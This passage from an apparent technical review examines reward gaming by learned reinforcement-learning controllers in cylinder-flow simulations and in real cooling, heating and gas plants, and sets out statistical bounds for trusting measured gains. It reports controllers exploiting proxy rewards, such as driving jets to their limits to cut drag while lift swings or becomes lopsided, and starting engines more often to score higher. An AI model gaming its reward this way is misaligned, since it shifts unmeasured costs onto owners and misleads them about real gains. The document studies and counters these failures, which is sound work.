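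| Jet position | Mean drag | Stated drag reduction | Standard deviation of lift | Mean lift | Standard deviation of jet flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 2.26 | 28% | 1.14 | −0.49 | 1.06 |
| 75° | 1.96 | 37% | 1.07 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| 90° | 2.44 | 33% | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 105° | 2.08 | 33% | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 120° | 2.60 | 17% | 1.21 | −0.75 | 0.59 |

The jets at 75° reduced drag the most, but lift fluctuated two to three times as much as with the jets at 90° or 105°. Jia and Xu conclude that this controller sacrificed stable lift for lower drag, and they compare this trade to the earlier cheating. The 75° jets also varied in strength far more than the others, and the reward didn't count the energy the jets used.

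The cylinder shook, whereas in the 2019 case it was pushed steadily to one side. Of the five positions, 75° had the mean lift closest to zero, so the average alone would have made this controller look best on lift as well.

The weight on lift could easily decide which result scores higher. If lift varies roughly as a sine wave, its average size was about 0.64 greater at 75° than at 105°, while the drag coefficient was 0.12 lower. If the penalty counts every swing, the controller at 75° would score higher for any weight below about 0.2. Jia and Xu call its result clearly suboptimal, but they don't quantify the harm from the extra shaking, and an owner whose structure could tolerate it might still prefer the lower drag.

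Jia and Xu's table lists a mean drag of 2.44 as a 33% reduction, but the other four rows imply an uncontrolled drag coefficient of 3.10 to 3.14, which would make the reduction about 22%. They treat the positions at 90° and 105° as about equally good, so the 2.44 is probably the error, and the correct value would be about 2.09. The table also lists a lift amplitude of 0.42 at 90°, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.44, which is impossible if both figures describe the same stretch of data. Still, like the standard deviations, the amplitudes are larger at 75° (1.17) than at the two better positions (0.42 and 0.44). Whether the error is in the 2.44 or the 33%, the controller at 75° has the largest drag reduction.

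### A better reward and a longer record

Jia and Xu then looked for ways to steady the flow. Their basic controller used only the current probe readings, and its reward had the usual drag and lift terms. The reshaped reward gives more weight to steady lift and also subtracts a multiple of

σ(C_D) + σ(C_L),

the standard deviations of drag and lift over one shedding cycle. It therefore penalises shaking directly. They compared four set-ups at Re 400, all with the jets at 105°.

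| Reward | Probe readings | Training settings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Current | Original | Drag and lift kept fluctuating |
| Original | Current | Changed | Drag fell greatly, but lift rose to its maximum |
| Reshaped | Current | Original | Drag and lift kept fluctuating |
| Reshaped | Current and past | Original | Drag and lift became steady |

With the changed training settings, the controller drove the jets to their limits and kept drag low but produced a large lift. Jia and Xu call this a "shortcut". The reward still included the lift penalty and converged smoothly, so the problem was not visible in the training curve. The new settings affected how much the controller explored, how far each update could change the policy, and how much data each update used. At Re 200, the same kind of change had made little difference to drag or lift.

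A reward that causes no trouble in one training run can therefore lead to gaming in another. The rough model above may explain why. When the penalty is small, the result can depend on whether training happens to get past the range where one-sided blowing lowers the reward. Jia and Xu recommend constraints on extreme actions. A limit on jet strength reduces the possible harm, but their controller already had such a limit and went straight to it.

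The reshaped reward didn't steady the flow by itself. The controller probably lacked information it needed, because a single set of readings doesn't show how the flow is changing. A probe can give the same pressure twice in a shedding cycle, once while the pressure is rising and once while it is falling, and the jets may need to do opposite things each time. This partial observation of the flow is a separate problem from the incomplete reward. When Jia and Xu also gave the controller past readings, which show how the flow is changing, drag and lift became steady.

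With both changes, their best controllers at Re 400 reduced drag by 34% and lift fluctuations by 99%.

Jia and Xu didn't test the original reward with past readings, so their comparison doesn't show whether the reshaped reward was necessary. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran something close to that test in *Dynamic feature-based deep reinforcement learning for flow control of circular cylinder*. They kept a simple lift penalty with a weight of 0.1 and gave the controller its last 30 readings and actions, which cover about two shedding cycles. At Re 100, with four pressure sensors on the cylinder, this increased the drag reduction from 6.4% to 8% and made lift steadier. At Re 1000, a controller with one sensor and the same kind of record reduced drag by about 47%, but the standard deviation of lift only fell from 2.76 to 1.61. The training algorithm and flow conditions differed from Jia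 and Xu's, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that past readings alone don't fully steady lift when the reward gives it little weight.

### Without a lift measurement

The researchers discovered the harm because their simulators calculate the force on every part of the cylinder's surface, so they could check the lift whether or not the reward included it. On a real structure, somebody would have to install a sensor to measure lift. An owner who measured only drag would have seen it fall by up to 18% with the unpenalised controller and preferred that controller to the one that achieved 8%. At Re 400, the same owner would have chosen the jets at 75°.

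Other records could have revealed the problem. The log of jet commands would show a jet stuck at full strength, and the probe readings would show a lopsided wake. But neither affects the drag figure, so someone would have to think to check them.

A drag reduction larger than the intended method could achieve can be a warning. At Re 100, stopping the vortices can reduce drag by at most about 8.6%, so an 18% reduction should make an engineer suspicious. At Re 400, Jia and Xu's steadied flow reduced drag by 34%, compared with 37% for the controller that shook the cylinder. This check can miss milder gaming, as it would have with Ren and colleagues' two controllers, whose steady one-sided blowing reduced drag by 7.63% and 7.47%.

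## Trials on real equipment

Nobody can compute the true objective after a trial on a real plant, unlike in the drag simulations. Real trials are also rare. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of learned building control used a real building. Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026), in *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, likewise describe most work in their area as simulations or short trials.

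### A factory heating network

Lademann and colleagues report a trial at the ETA Research Factory, a test plant at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Its heating network has two combined heat and power units (engines that burn gas to make both electricity and heat), a boiler and a heat store. Every three minutes, the learned controller chose among the 81 combinations of settings for these four units. A second store, which the controller couldn't operate directly, sits between these units and the factory. The water at the top of this store was supposed to be 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise. If the temperature in the middle went outside a wider safety range, the old control rules took over until it returned.

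The reward combines a monetary part, which covers electricity, gas and maintenance, with penalties for water at the wrong temperature, switching a unit on, engine runs shorter than the minimum, and ending a training episode early. The designers set the penalty weights using the old rules as a guide. The reward has no separate term for energy efficiency or carbon dioxide emissions.

The controller learned in a simulator. The table compares it with the old rules over 90 simulated days and three days on the plant.

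| Measure | Simulated, rules | Simulated, learned | Plant, rules | Plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean engine run (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

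This is a transfer failure, because the learned controller did worse than the rules on the plant in both cost and temperature, and the reward includes both. Its reward fell from about −15 a day in simulation to −99 on the plant, while the rules' reward fell from −20 to −32. The difference in cost could be chance over three days, but the temperature shortfall more than tripled, and Lademann and colleagues attribute most of the lost reward to it.

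The comparison is better controlled than most field trials. The weather hardly affects this network, and the team ran both controllers with the same heat demand, electricity demand and operating mode, so only the starting temperatures differed.

The simulator had looked reasonably accurate. After calibration, its electricity and gas totals over two days were within 6% and 5% of the plant's. But several calibrated parameters had ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges, which suggests an error elsewhere in the model. *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, also reports a separate 24-hour check in which the simulated figures were 13.3% too low for electricity and 11.6% too low for gas. Matching energy totals is also weak evidence that the simulator predicts water temperature well, and water temperature is where the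 learned controller failed. The 24-hour check used the old rules, whereas the learned controller kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. A simulator can be accurate under familiar operation and still rank an unfamiliar policy too high, as the theory of exploitable models allows.

The reward did not include energy efficiency. The learned controller was more efficient than the old rules in simulation but less efficient than them on the plant. Its efficiency barely changed, from 72.1% in simulation to 72.4% on the plant, while the rules' efficiency was five points higher on the plant than in simulation. The simulator may therefore have understated how efficient the rules were, although the 90 days and the three days covered different demand.

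Efficiency and carbon dioxide emissions are weak checks on the unrewarded part of the goal, because the reward already penalizes gas and electricity use, and an efficient plant uses less of both.

Engine wear is more informative. The mean run became so much shorter in simulation that the engine would start about 3.5 times as often if total running time stayed the same. The controller still respected the three-hour minimum, but the wear that this limit was supposed to prevent got worse. The reward penalized each start, and the controller evidently scored higher by starting more often despite the penalty. The second engine never ran, so all the starts fell on one machine, which the mean run length doesn't reflect.

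On the plant the mean run was 10.8 hours, close to the 11.2 hours under the rules. But three days is only long enough for six or seven runs of that length on a single engine, so a couple of long runs could have produced the whole difference from the simulation.

The team published the trial's records as *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*. The records include monitoring data at 60-second intervals and results for two other kinds of controller.

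### The commercial cooling trial

The trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane had the opposite result, with savings of 9% and 13% on real plants. Luo and colleagues could not replay the weather or the demand for cooling, so they needed a different way to compare fairly.

The controller used neural networks to reject settings that were likely to breach a sensor limit. The networks predicted sensor readings only 15 minutes ahead. To allow for error, the controller added one standard deviation, measured across the networks' predictions, to each predicted reading before checking it against its limit.

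The predictions were poor at first. The old rules had hardly varied some settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and load alone. The team wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge, such as how energy use should respond when a chiller's temperature changes by half a degree. To teach the networks some of these relationships, the team eventually trained them only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

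The learned controller and the reference controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's leftover effects wouldn't count towards the other. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

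An invented example shows why the buckets matter.

| Conditions | Reference power | Learned power | Saving | Reference hours | Learned hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 500 kW | 450 kW | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Hot | 1,000 kW | 950 kW | 5% | 60% | 40% |

The learned controller happened to run during more of the cool hours. It averaged 650 kW against 800 kW for the reference, an apparent saving of 19%. When hours with similar conditions are compared, the saving is only 5% in one condition and 10% in the other, or 7.5% overall if the two are equally common.

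The comparison was also fair, because engineers had tuned the reference controller while preparing the buildings for the trial. Luo and colleagues therefore expect larger savings over a typical plant.

The saving over a full year could still differ from the reported one. The learned controller did best in cool weather at low load. On hot, busy days the machines run close to capacity, which leaves less to optimise. One site's results cover 19 July to 1 November 2021, and the saving grew over the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that this came from more training data, software fixes or the cooler autumn weather. Only gains from the data and software fixes would carry over to the next summer.

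### What the comfort claim is based on

Luo and colleagues claim that occupants stayed as comfortable as before, and as evidence they offer a chart showing that the two controllers satisfied the sensor limits at similar rates. Their examples of these limits concern the plant, such as the temperature of the water it supplies. They report no room temperatures, humidity readings or surveys of occupants.

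Two controllers can satisfy the same limits equally often but deliver different conditions. If one supplies water at 43 °F and the other at 45 °F, both always satisfy a 45 °F limit. An optimiser that saves energy by supplying warmer water will tend to use up whatever margin the old rules left.

Engineers also loosened some limits during the trials. They loosened a few because both controllers were breaking them, and others after noticing that the reference controller took actions that the learned one wasn't allowed to take. The second kind of change may not be fair, because the reference controller might take such an action only occasionally, while an optimiser will take it whenever it saves energy.

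The load buckets provide some indirect support for the comfort claim. Engineers usually calculate a plant's load from the heat it removes. If Luo and colleagues did so, they would have compared the hours of a controller that saved energy simply by cooling less with other low-load hours, and much of the false saving would have disappeared. But a building can receive the same total cooling and still feel worse, because warmer water removes less moisture from the air.

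A serious loss of comfort seems unlikely, since the plants served occupied buildings for three months and the managers could switch the controller off at any time. But a mild loss could easily have gone unrecorded.

### A house with indoor measurements

A smaller trial shows how much indoor measurements can change the assessment of a controller. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) had a learned controller run the heat pump in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. After correction for outdoor temperature, the controller used 20.9% less energy than the ordinary thermostat.

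The house was also colder, averaging 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under the thermostat and a preferred average of 19.5 °C. When the researchers corrected for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, which removes the benefit of heating less, the saving fell to 8.0%. The expected share of dissatisfied occupants, calculated with a standard formula, rose from 7.3% to 13.5%, and occupants filed three complaints.

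The learned controller probably scored worse than the thermostat on its own reward, so its lower energy use and reduced comfort were probably not reward gaming. The reward deducted $0.15 per kilowatt-hour of energy and $3 for each degree-hour away from the preferred temperature. Averaging 1.2 °C too cold therefore brought a penalty of at least $86 a day, while a house kept at a constant 20 °C would have lost only $36 a day, for being too warm at night. On one cold day that the researchers describe, the learned controller used 13.5 kWh less than the thermostat, a saving of about $2.

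The likely cause is unfinished learning. The controller planned with a simpler internal cost function. Training adjusted the function's weights once a day, and most were still changing when the month ended. The thermostat also measured temperature in a different place from the controller's sensor.

Two of the three complaints came when the room was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour, so even an accurately measured indoor temperature was an imperfect measure of comfort.

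The energy figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 20.9% saving is 2.6% to 38.4%, and the thermostat's data came from a winter two years earlier.

A learned controller can also improve comfort rather than save energy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a trial by Silvestri and colleagues of a learned controller in a real building over a two-month cooling season. It improved indoor temperature control by 68% compared with the best rule-based controller and used no more energy.

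### Wear that both controllers share

Alternating controllers daily works well for comparing energy use, because a day's energy use mostly reflects that day's controller. It doesn't work for comparing wear, because both controllers run the same machines. If one damages a chiller, the other has to use the damaged chiller the next day.

Suppose the learned controller cuts energy use by 9% on a clean plant, but each month it runs raises the plant's energy use by 1%, no matter which controller is used afterwards. The 1% is invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose performance over months to years as scale and dirt build up. The table shows daily energy use in the same weather.

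| Time into the trial | Reference days | Learned days | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 910 | 9% |
| Three months | 1,015 | 924 | 9% |
| Two years | 1,120 | 1,019 | 9% |

After two years, the plant uses more energy on the learned controller's days than it originally did under the old rules. The trial still shows a 9% saving, because damage to the machines raises energy use by the same proportion on both the learned controller's days and the old rules' days. Running the trial for longer doesn't correct this. If the learned controller were gentler on the machines than the old rules, the trial wouldn't measure that benefit either.

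Breakdowns are just as hard to attribute. A pump that fails on one of the reference controller's days may have worn down mostly on the other days.

Alternating days can, however, compare the causes of wear, because each start, valve movement or hour at full load happens under the controller in use that day. Luo and colleagues recorded which machines were running, so they could have counted starts per day for each controller, but they don't report this. The risk of extra wear was probably low for the chillers, because a hand-written rule decided how many ran. The learned controller chose the number of pumps and cooling towers, which also wear out.

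### Two thermometers

In another case from the trial, the measured saving would have been the same whether or not the controller broke a limit. A chiller held its setpoint using its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The learned controller therefore set the chiller to 47 °F to bring the main sensor's reading to its 45 °F limit.

At most one of two sensors that disagree can be right. The table shows the water's true temperature in the two simplest cases.

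| | Chiller sensor reads 2 °F high | Main sensor reads 2 °F low |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller set to 45 °F | 43 °F | 45 °F |
| Chiller set to 47 °F | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| After the change, the 45 °F limit is | Kept | Exceeded by 2 °F |

In the first case, the plant had been overcooling its water and the learned controller corrected this. In the second, the plant had been running exactly at its limit and the controller pushed it past that limit. The trial's headline results could not distinguish the two cases. In both, the main sensor reads 43 °F before the change and 45 °F after it, and the energy saving is roughly 3% of the chiller's power, if each kelvin of warmer water saves about 3%.

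However, Luo and colleagues also plotted the chillers' temperature readings against the main sensor's for periods when only one chiller was running. If the sensors are accurate, the points should lie close to a diagonal line, but they don't always. In one plot, the points jump at the moment somebody calibrated the chiller sensors. This suggests the chiller sensors had been wrong, which makes the innocent explanation the more likely one.

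The plot isn't conclusive, because it is an example of sensor drift and may not show the same chiller or the same period as the 47 °F setting. If the technicians adjusted the chiller sensors to match the main one, the jump would show only that the sensors had disagreed. A third, freshly calibrated thermometer would have shown which sensor was wrong. Comparing the plant's chillers might also have helped, since if their sensors all differed from the main one by the same amount, the main one was probably at fault.

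Whoever was right here, a controller that runs at a temperature limit has no margin for sensor error. If the sensor is as likely to read low as high, the true temperature is over the limit about half the time. A reference controller that stays 3 °F below the limit can tolerate a 2 °F error in either direction.

### A gas plant and other reported savings

Companies have since reported savings of similar size, but in much less detail. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes learned controllers from the automation company Yokogawa at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the solution. Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator and introduced them one part of the unit at a time, leaving the plant's safety systems in place.

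The article reports preliminary reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam consumption and about 5% in power. Operators also report steadier running and fewer manual interventions. These figures could well be right, but the article gives no baseline period, trial length or margin of error. It also doesn't mention any correction for changes in the gas, which matters because gas with 10% less acid needs correspondingly less amine and steam.

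The article also gives no figures for the purity of the treated gas or for corrosion. Using less steam leaves more acid gas in the recycled amine, so a controller could save steam by running closer to the purity limit. An owner with a reliable purity meter and a well-chosen limit might be happy with that. The article says that the amine degrades less and that this should reduce maintenance. Both effects would help with the unrewarded part of the goal, but the article gives no numbers for either.

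Trane has also continued this kind of work through BrainBox AI, a company it bought. Climate Control News' *Groundbreaking AI deployment* reports that a pilot at three Amazon grocery warehouses cut energy use by nearly 15%. The article says the product works without compromising comfort, but describes no comfort measurements from the pilot.

Data centres are a somewhat easier case, since they have few occupants and their operators already monitor the temperatures that affect the machines. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a learned controller in a working data centre. It also mentions Google's claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy, which later researchers criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The alternating-day trial was clearly stronger in method than Google's claim.

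### What field trials can and cannot show

A field trial can measure the proxy reward on the real plant, which no simulation can do. Three days of testing were enough to expose the transfer failure at the ETA factory. A trial can also detect harm that appears quickly, as the month-long trial in Indiana did with cold rooms, but only if somebody measures that harm.

Wear takes much longer to show than a typical field test lasts. According to Mulayim and colleagues, all earlier peer-reviewed field tests of learned controllers in homes add up to 43 days. A heat pump that started every ten minutes for all 43 days would make about 6,200 starts, or 4% of the 150,000 its compressor might be rated for.

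Detecting slow harm also requires a comparison in which damage done by one controller doesn't affect the other's results. An owner with several similar machines could run each controller on a different one, although the machines may have differed from the start. Alternatively, before the learned controller takes over, engineers could fit a model of how much energy the old rules would use in given weather. If the plant then slowly deteriorates, its energy use will rise relative to this fixed baseline.

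Ali and colleagues built such a baseline for a hotel. Its predicted total energy use was within 0.07% of the actual figure for a 46-day period not used to fit it. For another 43-day period, it was off by nearly 8% because the hotel had started to use more energy at the same outdoor temperature and humidity. A baseline can't distinguish a change like that from damage by a controller.

They plan to refit the baseline every quarter, using days when the existing system runs the building, so that it stays accurate as the hotel changes. But if a learned controller has worn out the machines in the meantime, the refitted baseline will include the effects of that wear as part of normal energy use. Keeping the original baseline as well would help, since a growing gap between the two would be a reason to inspect the machines. Even then, energy use reveals only damage that makes the machines use more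 energy. Extra starts can take years off an engine's life without making it burn any more gas before it fails.

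## How much of a measured gain to believe

A trial gives a plant's owner one number, such as a 9% cut in energy use, and the owner's real gain may be quite different. Expressed in money, the number splits into parts:

measured gain = true gain + sensor error + chance + moved cost.

*Sensor error* is a gain that exists only in the readings. *Chance* is luck with things such as the weather and the load. It also includes *selection*, the luck that comes from trying several controllers and keeping the best. *Moved cost* is what the controller saved on the meter by using up something unmeasured, such as machine life. Any of these can be negative. If a controller wears the machines less than the old rules did, the owner gains more than the meter shows.

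| Part | Longer trial | Randomised trial | New sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Doesn't help | Cancels errors that affect both controllers equally | Removes it, if accurate |
| Chance | Shrinks it | Prevents a systematic advantage for either controller | Doesn't help |
| Selection | Removes it, if only data from after the choice count | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Moved cost | Reveals it only if it reaches a meter in time | Doesn't help | Reveals it, if it measures the right thing |

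In a randomised trial, a coin toss or similar method decides each morning which controller runs. Alternating the controllers daily, as the commercial cooling trial did, works nearly as well. Under either design, reducing the noise in the estimated saving takes more days. Suppose the daily saving, after correction for weather, has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If the days are independent, 36 daily comparisons give a standard error of 2 points, and 144 are needed to reduce it to 1 point.

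A power meter that always reads 2% high doesn't affect the percentage saving, because it inflates both controllers' figures equally. But if the meter reads low when machines run at part load, and the learned controller runs more machines at part load, the trial will show a saving that doesn't exist. Rewarding the controller on that meter's readings during training makes this worse, because the low readings will tend to push it towards part load.

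Selecting the best of several controllers inflates its measured saving, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose an engineer tries ten controllers, all exactly as good as the old rules, and each trial has a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will appear to save about 3.1%, and the best of a hundred about 5%. If the candidates' true savings also vary around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points, then on average half of the winner's measured saving is luck. Changing reward weights or training settings between trials is also selection, even if nobody counts the versions. The remedy is to test the winner again and use only the new data.

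### Why past correlation misleads

Moved cost is harder to deal with, and an owner might try to estimate it from past records. Suppose someone has worked out, for many past weeks under the old rules, both the proxy reward and the true objective. If the relation between them is roughly a straight line, then for another week under the same rules

expected true gain = b × measured gain, with b = r·σ_T/σ_P.

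Here b is the slope of the regression line, r is the correlation, and σ_T and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true objective and the proxy.

The slope reflects the mix of conditions the old rules produced, and a new policy produces a different mix. Here is an invented plant with three modes of operation.

| Mode | Share of time under old rules | Energy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
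| Gentle running | 49.5% | +1 | +1 |
| Hard running | 49.5% | −1 | −1 |
| Rapid cycling | 1% | +2 | −5 |

In the old records, the energy score and the true score have a correlation of 0.79, because rapid cycling was too rare to affect it much. The slope of the true score on the energy score is 0.87. A controller trained on the energy score will choose rapid cycling all the time, which raises that score by 1.98 above the old average. Based on the slope, we would expect a true gain of 1.71, but the true score falls by 4.95. More records from the old rules wouldn't help, since they would only give a more precise estimate of the same slope.

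The correlation can also come from a common cause. In cool weather a chiller uses less energy and is under less strain, so low bills and low wear occur together in the records. If a controller instead lowers the bill by starting compressors more often, that correlation gives no reason to expect low wear.

### A bound based on departure from the old controller

If the slope fails because the new policy leaves familiar conditions, limiting how far it leaves them should limit the failure. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions that occur under a base policy.

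Let m be the measured gain and g the true gain, each in standard deviations of the corresponding per-step reward under the base policy. Then

g ≥ (1/r)(m − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. For each combination of state and action, we take the ratio of how often it occurs under the new policy to how often it occurred under the old one. χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's operation, minus 1. If the new controller does only things that made up a fraction q of the old controller's operation, and does them in the same proportions, χ² is 1/q − 1. For the controller that always used rapid cycling, q was 1%, so χ² was 99.

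The proof is short.

1. Under the old policy, split the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. With both rewards in standard deviations, the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).
2. A change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its old standard deviation times √χ². This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the measured gain.
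4. The rest of the measured gain must be r times the true gain. Dividing by r gives the bound.

With r = 0.6 and a measured gain of 1, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33 when χ² is 1, but only at least −0.33 when χ² is 2.25. The guarantee is strongest when χ² is 1, because by step 2 a measured gain of 1 requires a χ² of at least 1.

The bound is hard to use on a plant because a 9% energy saving is often small compared with the ordinary variation in power. If hourly power has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean, the saving is only 0.3 standard deviations. With r = 0.6, the bound then stays above zero only if χ² is below about 0.14, so the new controller must keep to at least 88% of the old one's operation.

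Rule-based controllers usually give exactly one setting for each condition. If the learned controller chooses any other setting in that condition, χ² is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a version that compares only the plant's states. It requires that the true reward not depend on the action itself, so an engineer who cares about compressor starts would have to include the recent on/off history in the state.

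A bound below zero isn't evidence of gaming. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

### What the limit achieved in simulation

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained controllers on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They couldn't calculate χ² directly, so they trained a neural network to distinguish the new policy's records from the base policy's and estimated χ² from the network's output.

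They tested the method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small artificial world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. For insulin, they swapped the two rewards, making health the true objective and cost the proxy.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

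| Controller | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with χ² limit on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, with χ² limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

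Training on the proxy alone was worse than the base policy every time, and the limit on states and actions was better every time. (For tomatoes it even beat training on the true reward, which evidently doesn't always find the best policy.)

Limiting only the controller's actions failed for the epidemic and insulin. A controller can give slightly less insulin at each step without ever giving an unusual dose, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The same could happen in a cooling plant if each setpoint differs only slightly from the old one while the building slowly warms up. An owner who wants to limit departure from past operation should therefore monitor the conditions the plant reaches as well as its settings.

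The table somewhat overstates how well these limits work, because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A plant owner can't choose the strength that way.

### The worst case among correlated rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) criticize this method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. It trains against a single proxy, so its guarantee is weak if the true reward is the worst one consistent with the correlation. It can't use knowledge about what the true reward depends on. In the original code, the network that estimates departure gets too little training, so the controllers still enter conditions that the base policy never reached.

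Their alternative considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For a given controller, they derive a formula for the lowest true reward in that set, and they train the controller to make this worst case as good as possible. The corresponding bound is

g ≥ r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²).

The first term is the old regression prediction, in standard deviations. The second penalizes any departure beyond the minimum needed to produce the measured gain. The table compares the two bounds for r = 0.6 and a measured gain of 1.

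| χ² | Share of old operation kept | Guaranteed gain, original bound | Guaranteed gain, 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.33 | +0.60 |
| 1.56 | 39% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.25 | 31% | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 20% | −1.00 | −0.79 |

The newer bound is tighter, but both cross zero at the same departure, χ² = m²/(1 − r²), so an owner who only wants to know whether the true gain is certain to be positive can use either.

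In the traffic simulation, the worst case for a controller trained with the original method was about −19,600 standard deviations, compared with −268 for the new method. But the original method did better on the true reward, scoring −666 compared with −750 for the new method and −1,004 for the base policy. In the epidemic simulation, the original method scored −12.84, worse than the base policy's −12.01, while the new method scored −11.01. The original method's result conflicts with the improvement Laidlaw and colleagues reported for the same task, so its success there may depend on details of training.

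The new method's worst case was below zero in all five test environments, meaning that some reward consistent with the correlation would have been lower than under the base policy. The true reward still improved in all five. The worst case seems useful as a training target, but it was too pessimistic to certify any of these controllers.

Liu and colleagues can make the worst-case estimate less pessimistic by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. When the sum included only the proxy's features, the worst case for controllers trained this way was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the epidemic. When it included the true reward's features, some of which were missing from the proxy, the worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17. So the worst case was positive only when the proxy left out none of the features in the sum, and a plant owner who worries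 about unmeasured wear can't assume that.

Both methods also need a value for r, and neither has a principled way to choose it. In the traffic simulation, the new method scored −750 with r set to 0.3, but −1,034 with r at 0.5, which is worse than the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of cases where the true reward is known. With 50 independent cases and an estimate of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75. For a measured gain of 1, the largest departure that still guarantees a true gain is then between 1.2 and 2.3. If the true objective includes wear, somebody has to measure wear in each of the 50 cases.

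### A break-even calculation

An owner who can't measure a cost can still work out how large it would have to be to cancel the saving.

A cooling plant uses 2,000 MWh of electricity a year at $100 per MWh, so a 9% saving is worth $18,000 a year. Its chiller costs $600,000 and lasts 20 years, which is $30,000 a year. The saving disappears if the chiller's annual cost rises to $48,000, and that happens if its life falls to

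$600,000 / $48,000 = 12.5 years.

Interest hardly matters here. At 5% a year, the break-even life is 12.4 years.

A three-month trial uses 1.25% of the life of a chiller that lasts 20 years and 2% of the life of one that lasts 12.5 years. An inspection is unlikely to find a difference of 0.75 percentage points. Counting breakdowns wouldn't work either. If chillers failed at a constant rate, a three-month trial would need about 4,500 chillers under each controller for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

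However, the owner can often convert the break-even point into something countable. Suppose the old rules start the chiller twice a day and its life depends only on the number of starts. The break-even point is then 3.2 starts a day, or 288 starts over 90 days instead of 180, which anyone could count from the on/off log. The assumption about starts is weak, because a chiller also ages through corrosion, dirt and long hours at full load.

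The same method works for comfort. If the building holds 500 people whose employment costs $60,000 each per year, the saving equals 0.06% of their total employment cost, or about 17 seconds of an eight-hour day. A productivity loss of that size would cancel the saving, and no trial could detect it. But an equally small improvement would double the owner's gain, so the calculation justifies measuring room conditions but not assuming harm.

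### Held-out measurements

A held-out measurement, such as the count of starts, is probably the best-value check available. Many plants already log starts, valve movements and run hours, so checking them mainly takes an engineer's time. Measuring room temperature and humidity requires extra sensors. The owner should set the acceptable limit before the trial, for instance at the break-even point, because it is tempting to excuse a bad figure afterwards.

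A quantity that the reward already encourages indirectly is a poor check on a measured gain, as energy efficiency was in the factory heating trial. The number of equipment starts or the room humidity is more informative, because either can get worse while energy use improves.

A held-out measurement also loses value as the owner uses it to make choices. If the owner keeps rejecting controllers until the number of starts looks acceptable, that number has become part of the objective. The chosen controller's figure will then be partly luck, and its designers may have reduced starts in a way that increases some other kind of wear. Keeping one or two measurements out of these decisions until the end helps, though nothing on the list will reveal harm to something nobody thought to record.

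### Auditing the best hours

If a controller games its reward in only 2% of hours, an engineer who inspects 50 hours at random has a 36% chance of finding no gaming. Inspecting the hours with the highest measured reward is more efficient if gaming makes that reward high. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations. The policies that hacked the reward usually reached combinations of state and action that had a high proxy reward and a low true reward, and that the base policy almost never visited.

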